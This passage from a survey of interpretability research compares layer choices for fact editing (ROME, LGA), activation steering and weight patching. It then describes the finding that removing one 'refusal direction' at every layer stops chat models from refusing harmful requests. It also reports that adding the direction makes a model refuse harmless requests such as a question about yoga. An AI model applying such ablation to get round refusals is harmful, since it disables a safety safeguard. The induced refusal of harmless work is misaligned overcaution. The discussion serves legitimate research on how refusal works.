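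### Making the edit resemble the trace

Causal tracing restores a true answer after noise has damaged the subject, whereas ROME installs a false answer on a clean prompt. The mismatch between the tasks might explain why the results are unrelated. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing problems. Take the fact that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain:

- Error injection, the standard problem, makes the model answer "Sweden".
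- Tracing reversal makes it give whatever answer it gave when noise covered the subject.
- Fact erasure lowers the probability of "Spain".
- Fact amplification raises the probability of "Spain" further.
- Fact forcing adds noise to the subject, as tracing does, and changes the weights until the model answers "Spain" anyway.

They tried each problem with ROME, MEMIT (a relative of ROME that spreads the change over several layers), and fine-tuning of one layer or five. Editing success was most closely linked to tracing results in fact forcing. With fine-tuning of five layers, the choice of layer explained 63.4% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 66.6%, the largest gain for any combination of problem and method. Even here, someone editing the model would do better to ignore the tracing results and always use an early-to-middle layer.

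Hase and colleagues conclude that finding where the model's activations carry a fact during a forward pass (tracing) is a different problem from finding where a change to the weights would best alter the output (editing). They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that builds up over five or ten other layers, above or below it. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

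They still see some value in tracing, since it correctly identified the last subject token as the best position to edit on average. They also call their own hypothesis surprising, because swapping a transformer's layers usually damages the model badly, which suggests that where information enters the residual stream matters. Their tests cover only short factual prompts in English and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

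### One good layer for many facts

If tracing can't identify the best layer to edit for each fact, one fixed layer might work for all of them. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tested this on GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B with five datasets. They used R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME. For every fact, they tried every layer and kept the best result. They then compared these results with those from the "golden layer", their term for the single layer that works best across the whole dataset. They measured rewrite accuracy, the share of the new answer's tokens that the edited model predicts correctly.

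The fixed layer did nearly as well as the best layer for each fact. On three of the datasets (ZSRE, WikiRecent and CounterFact), it came within 2.4 percentage points in all three models, although several of these gaps were statistically significant. The comparison also somewhat favors the per-fact choice, because picking the best of dozens of attempts for each fact rewards lucky results.

The clear exceptions were GPT-2 XL and Gemma3-12B on WikiBio, where the new text is a long biographical statement instead of a short answer. In GPT-2 XL, the fixed layer reached 82.6%, compared with 89.0% when choosing the best layer for each fact. In Gemma3-12B, the figures were 85.4% and 93.0%. LLaMA2-7B had almost no gap on the same dataset, at 99.1% and 100%.

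Datta and colleagues conclude that golden layers depend on the model and are largely independent of the data. When they chose a layer using one dataset and edited facts from another, rewrite accuracy fell by only 1.8 points on average. WikiBio was again an exception. For Gemma3-12B, a layer chosen on CounterFact gave 68.1% on WikiBio, compared with 85.2% for a layer chosen on a WikiBio sample.

Trying every layer is slow, so they also propose layer gradient analysis, or LGA. It needs the gradient of the model's loss on the old answer, g, and on the new answer, g′, each with respect to the MLP weights of one layer. A gradient shows how small weight changes would raise or lower the loss. The score for a layer is the dot product of the two, summed over a sample of facts:

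score = Σ g · g′

LGA picks the layer with the highest score, after excluding layers with extreme values. The reasoning starts from the smallest weight change that would lower the loss on the new answer by a small amount δ. To a first approximation, its length is δ/‖g′‖. The dot product can't exceed ‖g‖ × ‖g′‖, so a high score rules out a very small g′ and puts an upper limit on the length of the change:

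length of change ≤ δG / (g · g′)

Here G is the largest ‖g‖ at any layer. The argument is about how far the weights have to move, and a layer can score well without being where the model commits to an answer.

LGA was about 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer, and it usually chose better layers than causal tracing did. On WikiBio with Gemma3-12B, for example, it raised rewrite accuracy from 68.2% to 81.2%. It doesn't always find the golden layer, though. On WikiBio with GPT-2 XL, it reached 74.8%, while the best fixed layer reached 82.6%.

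The table compares LGA with the average of three randomly chosen layers on ZSRE, a dataset of factual questions. The third column gives the range of golden layers across all five datasets, with layers numbered from zero.

| Model | Layers | Golden layers | Rewrite accuracy, random | Rewrite accuracy, LGA | Paraphrase accuracy, random | Paraphrase accuracy, LGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 15–19 | 85.4% | 98.5% | 59.2% | 81.5% |
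| LLaMA2-7B | 32 | 4–19 | 95.8% | 96.3% | 81.2% | 89.9% |
| Gemma3-12B | 48 | 13–35 | 82.0% | 95.4% | 76.9% | 88.0% |

In LLaMA2-7B, choosing the layer carefully raised rewrite accuracy by only half a point. This suggests that the wide range of its golden layers has little to do with the datasets, because when accuracy barely varies between layers, tiny differences decide which layer scores highest. The same model gained almost nine points on paraphrases, so the choice of layer matters much more for edits that have to work in new wordings. Three random layers are also a small sample, and in the other two models a poor choice of layer lost more than 13 points.

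### First block or last block

The best layer to edit also depends on the editing method. Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) showed this in *Behemoth*, using a model whose training data they controlled completely. They generated artificial facts about 120,000 subjects, each with six relations whose values were assigned at random. For example, relation 2 of subject 125 might have the value 48. They then trained a small Pythia model with six transformer blocks until it got about 95% of the facts right.

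ROME worked best at the first block, in agreement with activation patching, which pointed to that block's MLP at the subject token. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) reports a similar pattern in a two-layer model, where the first MLP scored higher in causal tracing.

With fine-tuning, by contrast, changing only the attention part or only the MLP of a single block could be enough to install the new answers for one or ten edits. The blocks differed more in how much other knowledge survived. When Iofinova and Alistarh changed ten facts, fine-tuning the last block preserved the rest especially well, although fine-tuning the first block's MLP also did well. Activation patching was a weaker guide to this result because it showed that the MLPs of all the blocks after the first were influential at the object token, and so did not single out the last block.

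ROME and fine-tuning probably differ because they can act at different tokens. ROME writes a value for a particular subject key, and later attention has to carry that value to the last position. Fine-tuning can change what the last block adds at the last position, just before the model produces the answer. A block can therefore be a good place to override an answer even if it does not help look up the fact.

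Another experiment supports this distinction between changing an answer and changing what the model knows. Iofinova and Alistarh made one relation determine another, so changing the first should also change the second. ROME changed the answer for the first relation every time, but the answer for the second only 90% of the time. When they used full fine-tuning to make the model forget the first relation for every subject, the second was almost unaffected, so the information was still in the model.

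The study shows that there is no single best layer to edit, even when the model, the data and the fact stay the same. But its model was trained on random tables and is very different from a large language model. It has only six blocks, so each one covers a sixth of its depth.

### Where training wrote a behaviour

Editing shows where an experimenter can write a new answer, but not necessarily where training wrote the original behaviour. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied the latter using a base model and a version of it further trained to follow instructions. They copied the weights of one attention head or one MLP neuron from the trained version into the base model and kept the prompt the same.

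They worked mainly with Llama-3.2-3B and with instructions that a program can check, such as writing only in capital letters or using no commas. To measure the effect, they first built a steering vector from the difference between prompts with and without the instruction. They then checked how closely the base model's activation matched that direction at a middle-to-late layer:

recovery = (match after copying − match in base model) / (match in trained model − match in base model)

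For comparison, they also copied activations from the trained model into the base model and used the same measure. On the capital-letters task, copying activations picked out mostly attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights picked out mostly neurons in the lower layers. The two sets overlapped little.

Sun and colleagues then removed or restored groups of components. Removing a few of the middle-layer heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring only those heads in the base model brought back little of it. Restoring the lower-layer neurons brought back much more. The heads therefore seem to gather and pass on a signal that originates below them. Another group of neurons, above the measuring point, appears to turn the signal into the output.

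As a check, they traced back from the 20 most important heads to the neurons that feed them. For the best-matching head, they had also identified an average of 54% of these neurons by copying weights. The average across all 20 heads was 35%. Results were similar in two larger Llama models.

This separation may explain why tracing is a poor guide to editing. A component can be essential for passing on information that its own weights don't contain. But the evidence is indirect, because Sun and colleagues studied instructions, not facts. Their method also needs two models and can find only what changed between them. They analyzed only the six tasks that gave a strong enough steering vector.

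### What a flat curve can say about commitment

An edit can change an answer only if later computation uses the edited layer's output. If an edit at layer L succeeds, the answer could still be changed in that way after layer L. The latest layer where an edit can work is therefore L or a later one, but the result doesn't show which.

Most of a flat success curve is therefore weak evidence about where a model commits to an answer. A successful edit at layer 1 of GPT-J shows only that the model had not irrevocably fixed its answer by layer 1. The latest layer at which edits succeed is more informative. For ROME in GPT-J, that layer is at least 25 of 28, a relative depth of 89%, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at layer 25 and Hase and colleagues did not test layers 26 and 27.

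The failure at layer 28 follows from the architecture, so it gives no upper bound on where the model commits to an answer. No attention remains after that layer's MLP to carry the change to the last position, as with a patch at an earlier token after the top layer. ROME could have an effect there only if the key at the last position happened to resemble the subject's key. Fine-tuning does not have this limit, because it can change the top MLP's output at the last position. Its success at the top would therefore be unsurprising in any transformer, and would be no better evidence of where the model normally settles its answer.

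The figure of 89% seems to conflict with Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's patching results, in which swaps at the country's name stopped working in the top third of the layers. The two studies used different models, but the way ROME constructs its value probably explains much of the gap. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz swapped in vectors from an ordinary run, and the top layers normally take little from that token. ROME searches for a vector that will make the remaining layers produce the new answer. That vector may be unlike anything the MLP writes on real text, the problem Grant and colleagues identified in other interventions. Success at layer 25 shows that a route from the subject to the output still exists, but the model may hardly use it on ordinary prompts.

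The best layer to edit also isn't reliable evidence of where a model commits to an answer. In GPT-2 XL, edits carried over to new wordings best at layer 18, a relative depth of 38%. Edits could work best there even if the model settles nothing at that layer. At much lower layers, the vector at "Needle" may not yet distinguish the Space Needle from other needles, and edits at much higher layers leave fewer layers to use the new value. The best layer also differs a lot between models. In Gemma3-12B, Datta and colleagues got the best paraphrase accuracy at layer 40 of 48, on both datasets where they measured it.

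Editing could give a tighter estimate if researchers tested every layer near the top and allowed only values that the MLP produces on real text. They would also need to swap ordinary activations at the same token, in the same model and on the same prompts. If the edits and the swaps stopped working at the same layer, that layer would be a credible limit on how late in the model the answer still depends on the subject token. None of these editing studies made that comparison.

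## Activation steering: which layers respond to an added direction

Which layers respond best to activation steering depends heavily on the kind of output being steered. Steering has worked best in the top few layers for one-word factual answers, and between the middle and about three quarters of the way up for the tone of a longer text. These results show where adding a vector is effective, which may not be where the model commits to an answer.

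### Building and adding the vector

The usual steering vector is a difference of means. To steer towards joy, for example, the experimenter computes this at the chosen layer:

d = average activation on joyful examples − average activation on neutral examples

If the two groups are otherwise similar, whatever they share mostly cancels out. The experimenter then adds a multiple of d to the residual stream, h, while the model processes a new prompt:

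new h = h + α × d

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes away from joy.

The residual stream is longer at some layers than at others, so a push of a given length can be large at one layer and small at another. To compensate, some experimenters rescale d to a vector v of length 1 and make the push proportional to the length of the stream, written ‖h‖:

new h = h + α × ‖h‖ × v

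If h has length 200 and α is 0.12, the push has length 24.

### What a layer sweep can compare

In a layer sweep, the experimenter repeats the intervention at one layer after another, keeping the prompts, strength and token positions the same. The experimenter usually recomputes the vector for each layer, because the direction that represents a concept such as joy differs from layer to layer. The score for each layer might be the change in one word's probability or a classifier's rating of how joyful the generated text is.

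Testing every layer at the same strength can miss a layer that responds only to stronger steering, but steering too strongly makes the text repetitive or nonsensical. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) increased the strength in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters while a language model rated the fluency of the output. As long as normalised fluency stayed at 0.8 or higher, about 94.5% of the total gain in probability went to tokens already in the top 2.5% of the model's candidates. Random directions gave much the same pattern, which suggests that the prompt sets this limit, not the choice of vector. Steering can therefore fail because the target answer doesn't fit the prompt, even if the model has not yet settled on another answer.

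Early steering studies mostly used middle layers. Contrastive Activation Addition, a difference-of-means method from 2024, worked best there, and steering at the middle layer became a common rule of thumb.

### Factual answers respond near the top

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, April 2026) showed that this rule fails for short factual answers. The main experiments used Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers numbered from 0 to 25, and five kinds of prompt: arithmetic, geography, sequences such as the days of the week, word transformations such as opposites, and analogies. For each kind, Billa chose one target answer, such as "9" for arithmetic. The steering vector was the average activation on prompts with that answer minus the average on the other prompts. Billa added this vector to the model's activations on the other prompts and measured how much the target answer's probability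 rose.

Steering at the middle layer had almost no effect on any of the five. It worked best at layers 22 to 24, which are 85% to 92% of the way through the model. In a separate test, Billa steered prompts about London towards Paris. At layer 22, the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Steering at layer 13 with the same method left the text unchanged. OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, responded to steering at layer 13 but not at layer 8.

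Billa proposes a way to predict the best layer without steering, called the linear accessibility profile. Its main component is the accuracy of the logit lens:

lens accuracy at layer L = share of prompts for which the lens ranks the correct answer first at layer L

In Gemma-2-2B, lens accuracy was zero for all five kinds of prompt up to layer 15 and rose sharply from about layer 18. For arithmetic, it was still zero at layer 19, then reached 26% at layer 21 and 69% at layer 23. Three other transformers showed the same late rise.

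The profile also includes the accuracy of a small neural network that Billa trained to correct the activation before the lens reads it. If this network succeeds where the plain lens fails, the layer contains the answer in a form that the output layer can't read directly. The gap is largest for geography, where the network reaches 100% accuracy and the lens reaches 28%, each at its best layer. A third component measures how strongly the remaining layers amplify a small random disturbance.

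Billa uses the two accuracies to distinguish three regimes. Where neither the trained network nor the lens can recover the answer, the model does not yet represent it and no steering method can work. Where only the trained network can, difference-of-means steering fails, though more elaborate methods might succeed. Where both can, difference-of-means steering works.

The evidence best supports the third regime. For each kind of prompt, Billa compared lens accuracy with steering effect across the 26 layers and found rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.87, where 1 would mean that both measures put the layers in the same order. The correlations are partly due to both measures rising with depth. With depth held constant, the pooled correlation was 0.51.

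Billa's account of the lower layers is less well supported. Billa writes that at layer 15 the trained network exceeds 70% accuracy on all five kinds of prompt. But in the tabulated results, its best accuracy at any layer is 65% for word transformations and 63% for analogies, and it passes 50% only at layers 19 and 20. The middle layer may therefore fail for different reasons on different tasks. The claim that no method can work in the lowest regime is also too broad, because Billa tested only difference-of-means vectors. ROME could change factual answers from layer 1 of GPT-J, though by searching for a suitable vector at the subject token.

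Lens accuracy is a good guide to which layer to steer, but it adds little to the simpler rule of always steering at layer 24, the second from the top. With the anomalous final layer excluded, steering at the layer with the highest lens accuracy gave at least 99.6% of the best possible effect on every kind of prompt. Steering at layer 24 gave the same or nearly the same result on three kinds of prompt, but 92% of the best effect on arithmetic and 79% on geography. Two of the steering vectors also came from very few target prompts, four for word transformations and three for analogies.

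Lens accuracy may be more useful for predicting which concepts can be steered at all. Billa built 24 pairs of one-word answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", and compared each pair's peak lens accuracy with its largest steering effect. The rank correlation was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models, partly because many pairs scored near zero on both measures. Among pairs with lens accuracy above 10%, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models.

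Refusal behaved differently. In the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the refusal direction already separated harmful from harmless prompts with 98.8% accuracy at the middle layer, and subtracting it changed the model's behaviour from layer 8 upwards. Billa measured how well the direction separated the two groups, rather than lens accuracy, because a refusal can begin with many different words. This separation had a correlation of 0.945 with the steering effect over the eight layers tested.

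The late peaks for facts do not show where the model commits to an answer. Billa grouped prompts by their answers, so the vectors resemble the output-centred ones that Haim and McNamee found effective in the last third of the layers. Near the output, such a vector can raise the target word's score almost directly, whatever the model was about to answer. The results do show that a model's answer can still be changed at over 90% of its depth, as Pham and colleagues also found with patching.

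### Tone and emotion respond lower down

When experimenters score a property of a whole text, such as its sentiment, the best layers are lower. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) steered the sentiment of text from MDLM, a 12-layer diffusion model that fills in its text over many steps. The study used a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into many separate features, and changed 50 sentiment features in each of three neighbouring layers. The score was the difference in the share of positive texts between the strongest push towards positive sentiment and the strongest push towards negative sentiment.

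The swing in the share of positive texts was 74.2 percentage points in layers 5 to 7, 70.3 in layers 7 to 9, 62.1 in layers 8 to 10, and 59.8 in layers 9 to 11. Nearly all of the decline came from steering toward positive text, which raised the share to 76.0% in layers 5 to 7 but only 62.7% in layers 9 to 11. Steering toward negative text brought it below 3% in every window. Zhou and colleagues did not test windows starting below layer 5, so the best layers could be lower still. Steering also remained quite effective in layers 9 to 11, unlike at the middle layer in Billa's factual tasks.

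In a diffusion model, a direction added in the top layers also has more ways to affect the output, because the words produced at one step become input to the next. The exact depths may therefore not apply to models that generate one token at a time.

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, ran a finer sweep on three such models, which process text, audio and images. They built emotion vectors by difference of means, removed the two directions along which activations varied most, and scaled each added vector to 12% of the residual stream's norm. A separate classifier then rated the emotion in the model's text.

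One study steered Qwen2.5-Omni-7B toward joy, anger and sadness at each of its 28 layers and generated 16,800 texts. Steering had almost no effect in layers 0 to 5 or 25 to 27. The effect for joy was largest at layer 18, where the classifier's average probability of joy rose by 19 percentage points. Anger peaked at layer 17 with a rise of 8 points, and sadness at layer 20 with a rise of 4. The peak for the three emotions combined moved from layer 18 to layer 20 when the steering strength increased from 8% to 12%.

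Wang and colleagues also trained probes to recognise emotion at each layer. The best layer for steering was 7 to 10 layers away from the best layer for the probe:

| Model | Layers | Best layer for the probe | Relative depth | Best layer for steering | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 1.00 | 20 | 0.74 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 0.81 | 15 | 0.48 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 0.29 | 19 | 0.54 |

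They call the band from 0.48 to 0.74 an architectural invariant, but three models are too few to support that conclusion. Three depths chosen at random would fall this close together about one time in six. The MiniCPM result is also doubtful, because steering towards joy at four layers at once had no clear effect in that model.

In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered at about two thirds of the model's depth. They added emotion vectors at the image tokens of face photographs, scaling each vector to half the length of the layer's average activation. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this raised the log probability of the matching emotion by 4.96 on average, which corresponds to multiplying its probability by about 140. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

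This shows that, at least for a push this large, the answer still depends on earlier tokens in layers above two thirds depth. It does not show that two thirds is the best depth, because there is no comparison between layers. Haim and McNamee, using a different kind of model and task, estimate that the input tokens' influence ends at about the same depth.

### Readable layers and steerable layers

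Researchers often steer at the layer where a probe is most accurate. Wang and colleagues report that this can make steering 26 times weaker. In Qwen2.5-Omni, steering towards joy at layer 27, where the probe was most accurate, raised the classifier's rating by 2 points, while their preferred method raised it by 55. But the preferred method steers at four layers, so its larger effect may come partly from the number of layers. Steering at layer 18 alone raised the rating by 15 points, about seven times the effect at layer 27. That ratio is very uncertain because the test used only 30 prompts and the confidence intervals overlap. The sweep over all 28 layers is better evidence that layer 27 is a poor choice.

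Probes can mislead partly because they succeed so easily. For each of Billa's factual tasks, a simple probe distinguished target prompts from the others with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, including the many layers where steering had no effect. With 2,304 dimensions, some direction nearly always separates two groups, whether or not the model uses it.

When probe accuracy barely changes between layers, the layer where it peaks is nearly arbitrary. Zhou and colleagues describe a "stark" gap between probing and steering because steering worked best in windows below the layers with the most accurate probes. But probe accuracy in MDLM was 82.7% at layer 5 and only 84.7% at its peak in layer 8. These results are stronger evidence that probe accuracy is a weak guide to steering than that the two processes happen in different places.

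Shafran and Geva give more direct evidence that probes can find directions the model uses little. They measured how much moving slightly along a direction changes the model's output. Difference-of-means directions had about 26% more influence than directions found by probes. When they restricted probes to the directions with the most influence on the output, steering improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and the probes' accuracy fell by only 3%.

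With the logit lens, Wang and colleagues found that the word for the target emotion typically entered the top 50 candidates at layer 23 of Qwen2.5-Omni. They explain the gap by inferring that the model has committed to its next token by layer 27, so steering can no longer change it. Billa's results count against this explanation. Steering factual answers worked best in the layers where the lens could already read them, so a readable answer can evidently still be replaced. The failure at layer 27 is more likely due to the kind of vector and the kind of output.

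### Why the best layers differ

The choice of layer probably matters because it determines how many later layers can process the added direction. When a joy direction is added at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-Omni, the nine remaining layers can turn it into words that fit the sentence, and their attention can carry it to later tokens. When the same vector is added after the top layer, it only raises the scores of some words and lowers others, regardless of context. Changing scores this way is enough to replace "London" with "Paris", but it works poorly for making a paragraph joyful.

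A direction added at an earlier layer also passes through more layers that can distort it. Billa added small random disturbances to arithmetic prompts and found that the change in output scores per unit of disturbance fell from 1,038 at layer 18 to 415 at layer 24, so the layers in between amplify random disturbances as well as useful ones. Shafran and Geva found that the output is sensitive to only a few of several thousand directions, roughly 8 to 13 in early layers and 37 to 97 in later ones. These directions also vary with the prompt, so a direction averaged over many prompts can easily miss them in the early layers.

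Wang and colleagues tried to capture this balance in a formula that multiplies the amount by which the probe's accuracy exceeds a threshold by the number of layers remaining beyond a minimum. The formula predicted the steering peak exactly in Qwen2.5-Omni and missed by one layer in Phi-4-Multimodal. These two close matches are weak support because both thresholds were fitted separately to each model. In MiniCPM, the formula missed by nine layers even after fitting.

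Alignment with the output words matters as well. Shafran and Geva express the effect of a small push as a product of three factors:

change in the concept's probability ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity measures how much the push changes the token scores. Alignment is the correlation between those changes and the words that express the concept, so a negative value means that the push suppresses them. Responsiveness depends on the total probability, q, that the model already gives to those words:

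responsiveness = √(q(1 − q))

If q is 50%, responsiveness is 0.5. If q is 1%, responsiveness is about 0.1, so the same push has about a fifth of the effect. Across 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%.

Billa's lens accuracy is related to alignment, but it leaves out how the remaining layers change the vector's effect. Billa justifies the measure by treating the vector as if it went straight from the chosen layer to the output. This approximation is reasonable for layers near the output but poor for middle layers, which may explain why lens accuracy suits one-word answers. Shafran and Geva calculate the effect through all the remaining layers, so a vector can count as aligned even if the lens cannot connect it with any relevant word.

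The length of the residual stream is another source of disagreement between sweeps. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, found that in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this length grows quickly in the early layers, levels off in the middle and rises steeply near the output. Later layers normalise the stream before reading it, so the effect of a push depends on its size relative to the stream. A push of length 10 is 20% of a stream of length 50 but only 5% of one of length 200. Without scaling, higher layers can look unresponsive because the push is relatively small there. This may explain part of the decline that Zhou and colleagues saw, since they did not scale their pushes to the stream. It can't explain why steering failed at layers 25 to 27 in Qwen2.5-Omni, because Wang and colleagues did scale theirs.

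Scaling the added vector to the stream's length does not make the layers fully comparable either. If a vector added at 12% of the stream's length at an early layer has length 6, and the stream later grows to length 300, the vector then makes up only 2% of the stream, unless the layers in between amplify it. Differences in length can also affect comparisons between concepts. Billa added unscaled vectors, and on Gemma-2-2B the vector for "even" and "odd" had length 13.9, compared with 112.5 for "Europe" and "Asia". Billa attributes the failure to steer between "even" and "odd" to the vector's direction, which does not point towards the word "odd". But a vector one eighth as long would probably have had less effect anyway.

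### Recovery after a push

Higher layers might also cancel a direction added at a single layer. They can counteract information that is already present, as the top two layers of Qwen2.5-3B did with correct letter counts, but there is little evidence that they cancel an added direction within the same forward pass. Billa and Wang et al. scored only the output, so their sweeps can't show whether higher layers cancelled the direction or just didn't use it. Distinguishing the two would require tracking the added vector through each later layer.

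There is better evidence that models recover over the course of a response. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain everyday topics while steering it towards something unrelated at every generated token. In one case, the model began a probability lesson by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation. It restarted and improved in 3.8% of steered responses, compared with under 1% in four smaller models. It never restarted in 7,892 trials without steering.

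The restarts seem to depend largely on the text the model has already written. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an off-topic opening, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did. The recovery therefore happens across many forward passes and does not show which layers resist an added direction. It could still affect a layer sweep that scores whole responses, because a direction that changes the first sentence may appear to have less effect if the model recovers later in the response.

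### Steering at several layers

If a direction added at one layer is too weak or fades in later layers, adding more at those layers may help. Wang and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-Omni towards joy at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 and got 3.6 times the effect of steering at layer 18 alone. They also tested 12 pairs of layers. Eight pairs for joy and seven for anger had a larger effect than the sum of the two layers' separate effects. For sadness, half of the pairs did worse than the best single layer.

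These gains could come from the greater total strength of the intervention, so they don't show that the layers reinforce one another or that repeated pushes overcome repair. Four pushes of 12% add up to much more than one, and Wang and colleagues did not compare them with a single push of the same total strength. The effect of steering can also rise slowly at first and then quickly, in which case doubling the strength at one layer would more than double its effect too.

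Choosing a set of layers by trial and error quickly becomes impractical. A 32-layer model has 35,960 possible sets of four. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, avoid the search by scoring each layer from the activations they have already collected to build the vector:

score = discriminability + consistency

Sun, Peng and colleagues choose layers using a score with two parts: discriminability, which measures how well a layer separates positive from negative examples, and consistency, which measures how closely the difference within each pair of examples matches the overall steering direction. They report better steering than with earlier ways of choosing layers. But both parts of the score come from reading activations, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the rest of the model will respond to a direction added at that layer.

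### How stable the best layer is

Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, tested how much the choice of layer changes when the wording of the examples changes. They used LayerNavigator to choose layers in five models, with yes-or-no questions about personality traits and goals. They then replaced words in the examples with near-synonyms or altered some characters, built new steering vectors from the changed examples, and ran LayerNavigator again.

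According to the abstract, the chosen layer moved by up to 17 layers, but the highest average in the tables is 20, for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. The shift depended on the method used to build the vector. In the main results, which cover three models and three traits, it averaged about ten layers for vectors from principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, and about four for difference-of-means vectors.

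These are shifts in LayerNavigator's choice, which is not always the layer where steering works best. Le and Le found the best layer separately by trying them all. For difference-of-means steering towards conscientiousness in Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, LayerNavigator's choice was one layer from the best with the original wording and, on average, 15 layers from it with the altered wording. The choice had moved by only three layers, so the best layer must have moved by at least 11.

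Such a large move doesn't necessarily mean that the model processes the reworded questions at a different depth. Le and Le selected the changes to make steering fail, and ordinary typing errors might have much less effect. Steering was also weak at every layer on the altered questions, and small differences can move the peak of a nearly flat curve a long way. Whatever the cause, a layer where steering works well on clean examples may not be the best one for the inputs a model actually receives.

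The choice of model can matter even more. *Steering off Course* (Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) tested two related methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Both methods compress worked examples of a task, such as giving the past tense of a verb, into a single vector, then insert it while the model handles a new case without examples. The study tried every layer and, for one of the methods, strengths from 0.5 to 64. Results varied widely between models, and many models showed little or no improvement even at their best settings. We can learn very little from the peak of a layer sweep in those models, because no layer responds well to the added vector.

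## Ablating the refusal direction: what removal can and cannot locate

Removing a single direction from a chat model's residual stream can stop it from refusing harmful requests. The experiment that established this removed the direction at every layer at once, so it shows what refusal depends on, but not at which layer the model commits to refusing. Later studies that varied the depth show where refusal can still be changed, which may be many layers after the model first commits to it.

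### One direction from many candidates

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded activations at the tokens that the chat format places after the instruction, such as the marker that opens the model's turn. For each layer and each of these tokens, they subtracted the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean on harmful ones to get a candidate direction. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidates.

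They then chose one direction per model by testing the candidates on other prompts. Removing the direction had to reduce refusals of harmful requests while hardly changing the model's predictions on harmless ones, and adding it had to make the model refuse harmless requests. At this stage they measured refusal by the probability of typical opening tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot".

Removal works by projection. If x is the residual stream at some point and r is the chosen direction, scaled to length 1, the new vector is:

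x′ = x − (r · x) r

The dot product r · x is the component of x along r, and the formula subtracts that component. If x is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), then x′ is (0, 4).

Arditi and colleagues applied this formula at every token position and twice in every layer, before attention and before the MLP. They added the direction only at the layer it came from, but also at every token position.

The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and removing the direction sharply reduced these refusals. Adding it sharply increased refusals of harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to describe the physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal in these models. They don't claim to know what it represents, but suggest that it could be a concept such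 as harm or danger.

### The source layer is not the decision layer

An appendix lists the layer from which each chosen direction came, numbered from zero:

| Model | Layers | Source layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 24 | 15 | 63% |
| Qwen 7B | 32 | 17 | 53% |
| Qwen 14B | 40 | 23 | 58% |
| Qwen 72B | 80 | 62 | 78% |
| Yi 6B | 32 | 20 | 63% |
| Yi 34B | 60 | 37 | 62% |
| Gemma 2B | 18 | 10 | 56% |
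| Gemma 7B | 28 | 14 | 50% |
| Llama-2 7B | 32 | 14 | 44% |
| Llama-2 13B | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| Llama-2 70B | 80 | 21 | 26% |
| Llama-3 8B | 32 | 12 | 38% |
| Llama-3 70B | 80 | 25 | 31% |

Arditi and colleagues removed every candidate direction at all layers, whichever layer it came from. Comparing candidates therefore shows which direction works best, but it doesn't show the depth at which the models decide to refuse.

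Suppose a model adds 2 units along the refusal direction r at layer 10, 3 at layer 20 and 1 at layer 30. Removing r at every layer deletes each contribution as soon as the layer writes it. Refusal would stop no matter which contribution it depended on, so the result doesn't show which layer mattered.

The selection rule also limits how late a source layer can be, because Arditi and colleagues accepted only directions from the first 80% of the layers. Close to the output, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts may be little more than a direction that raises the score of "I", and removing that direction would only block a word. The limit makes sense for their purpose, but it excludes the last fifth of every model's layers from the table. For Qwen 72B, the chosen layer was 62 and the latest permitted was 63, so a later layer might have scored better.

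Repeating the search can also change the source layer. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used two of the same models with other prompts in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They again took the direction to remove from layer 12 for Llama-3 8B, but for Qwen 7B they took it from layer 14 instead of layer 17. They added directions at layer 16 in Llama-3 8B, so the layer depended on the intervention even within one model and study.

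The additions do give some evidence about depth, because Arditi and colleagues made each one at a single layer. If adding the direction at layer 62 of Qwen 72B makes the model refuse a harmless request, compliance was still reversible at that layer. As with a successful ROME edit, this gives only a lower limit on the latest layer at which the intervention can work. The effect also varied widely in strength. In Llama-3 70B, the average score corresponds to a probability of about 53% that the response opens like a refusal, compared with over 99.9% in Llama-3 8B.

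### Removing the direction from part of the network

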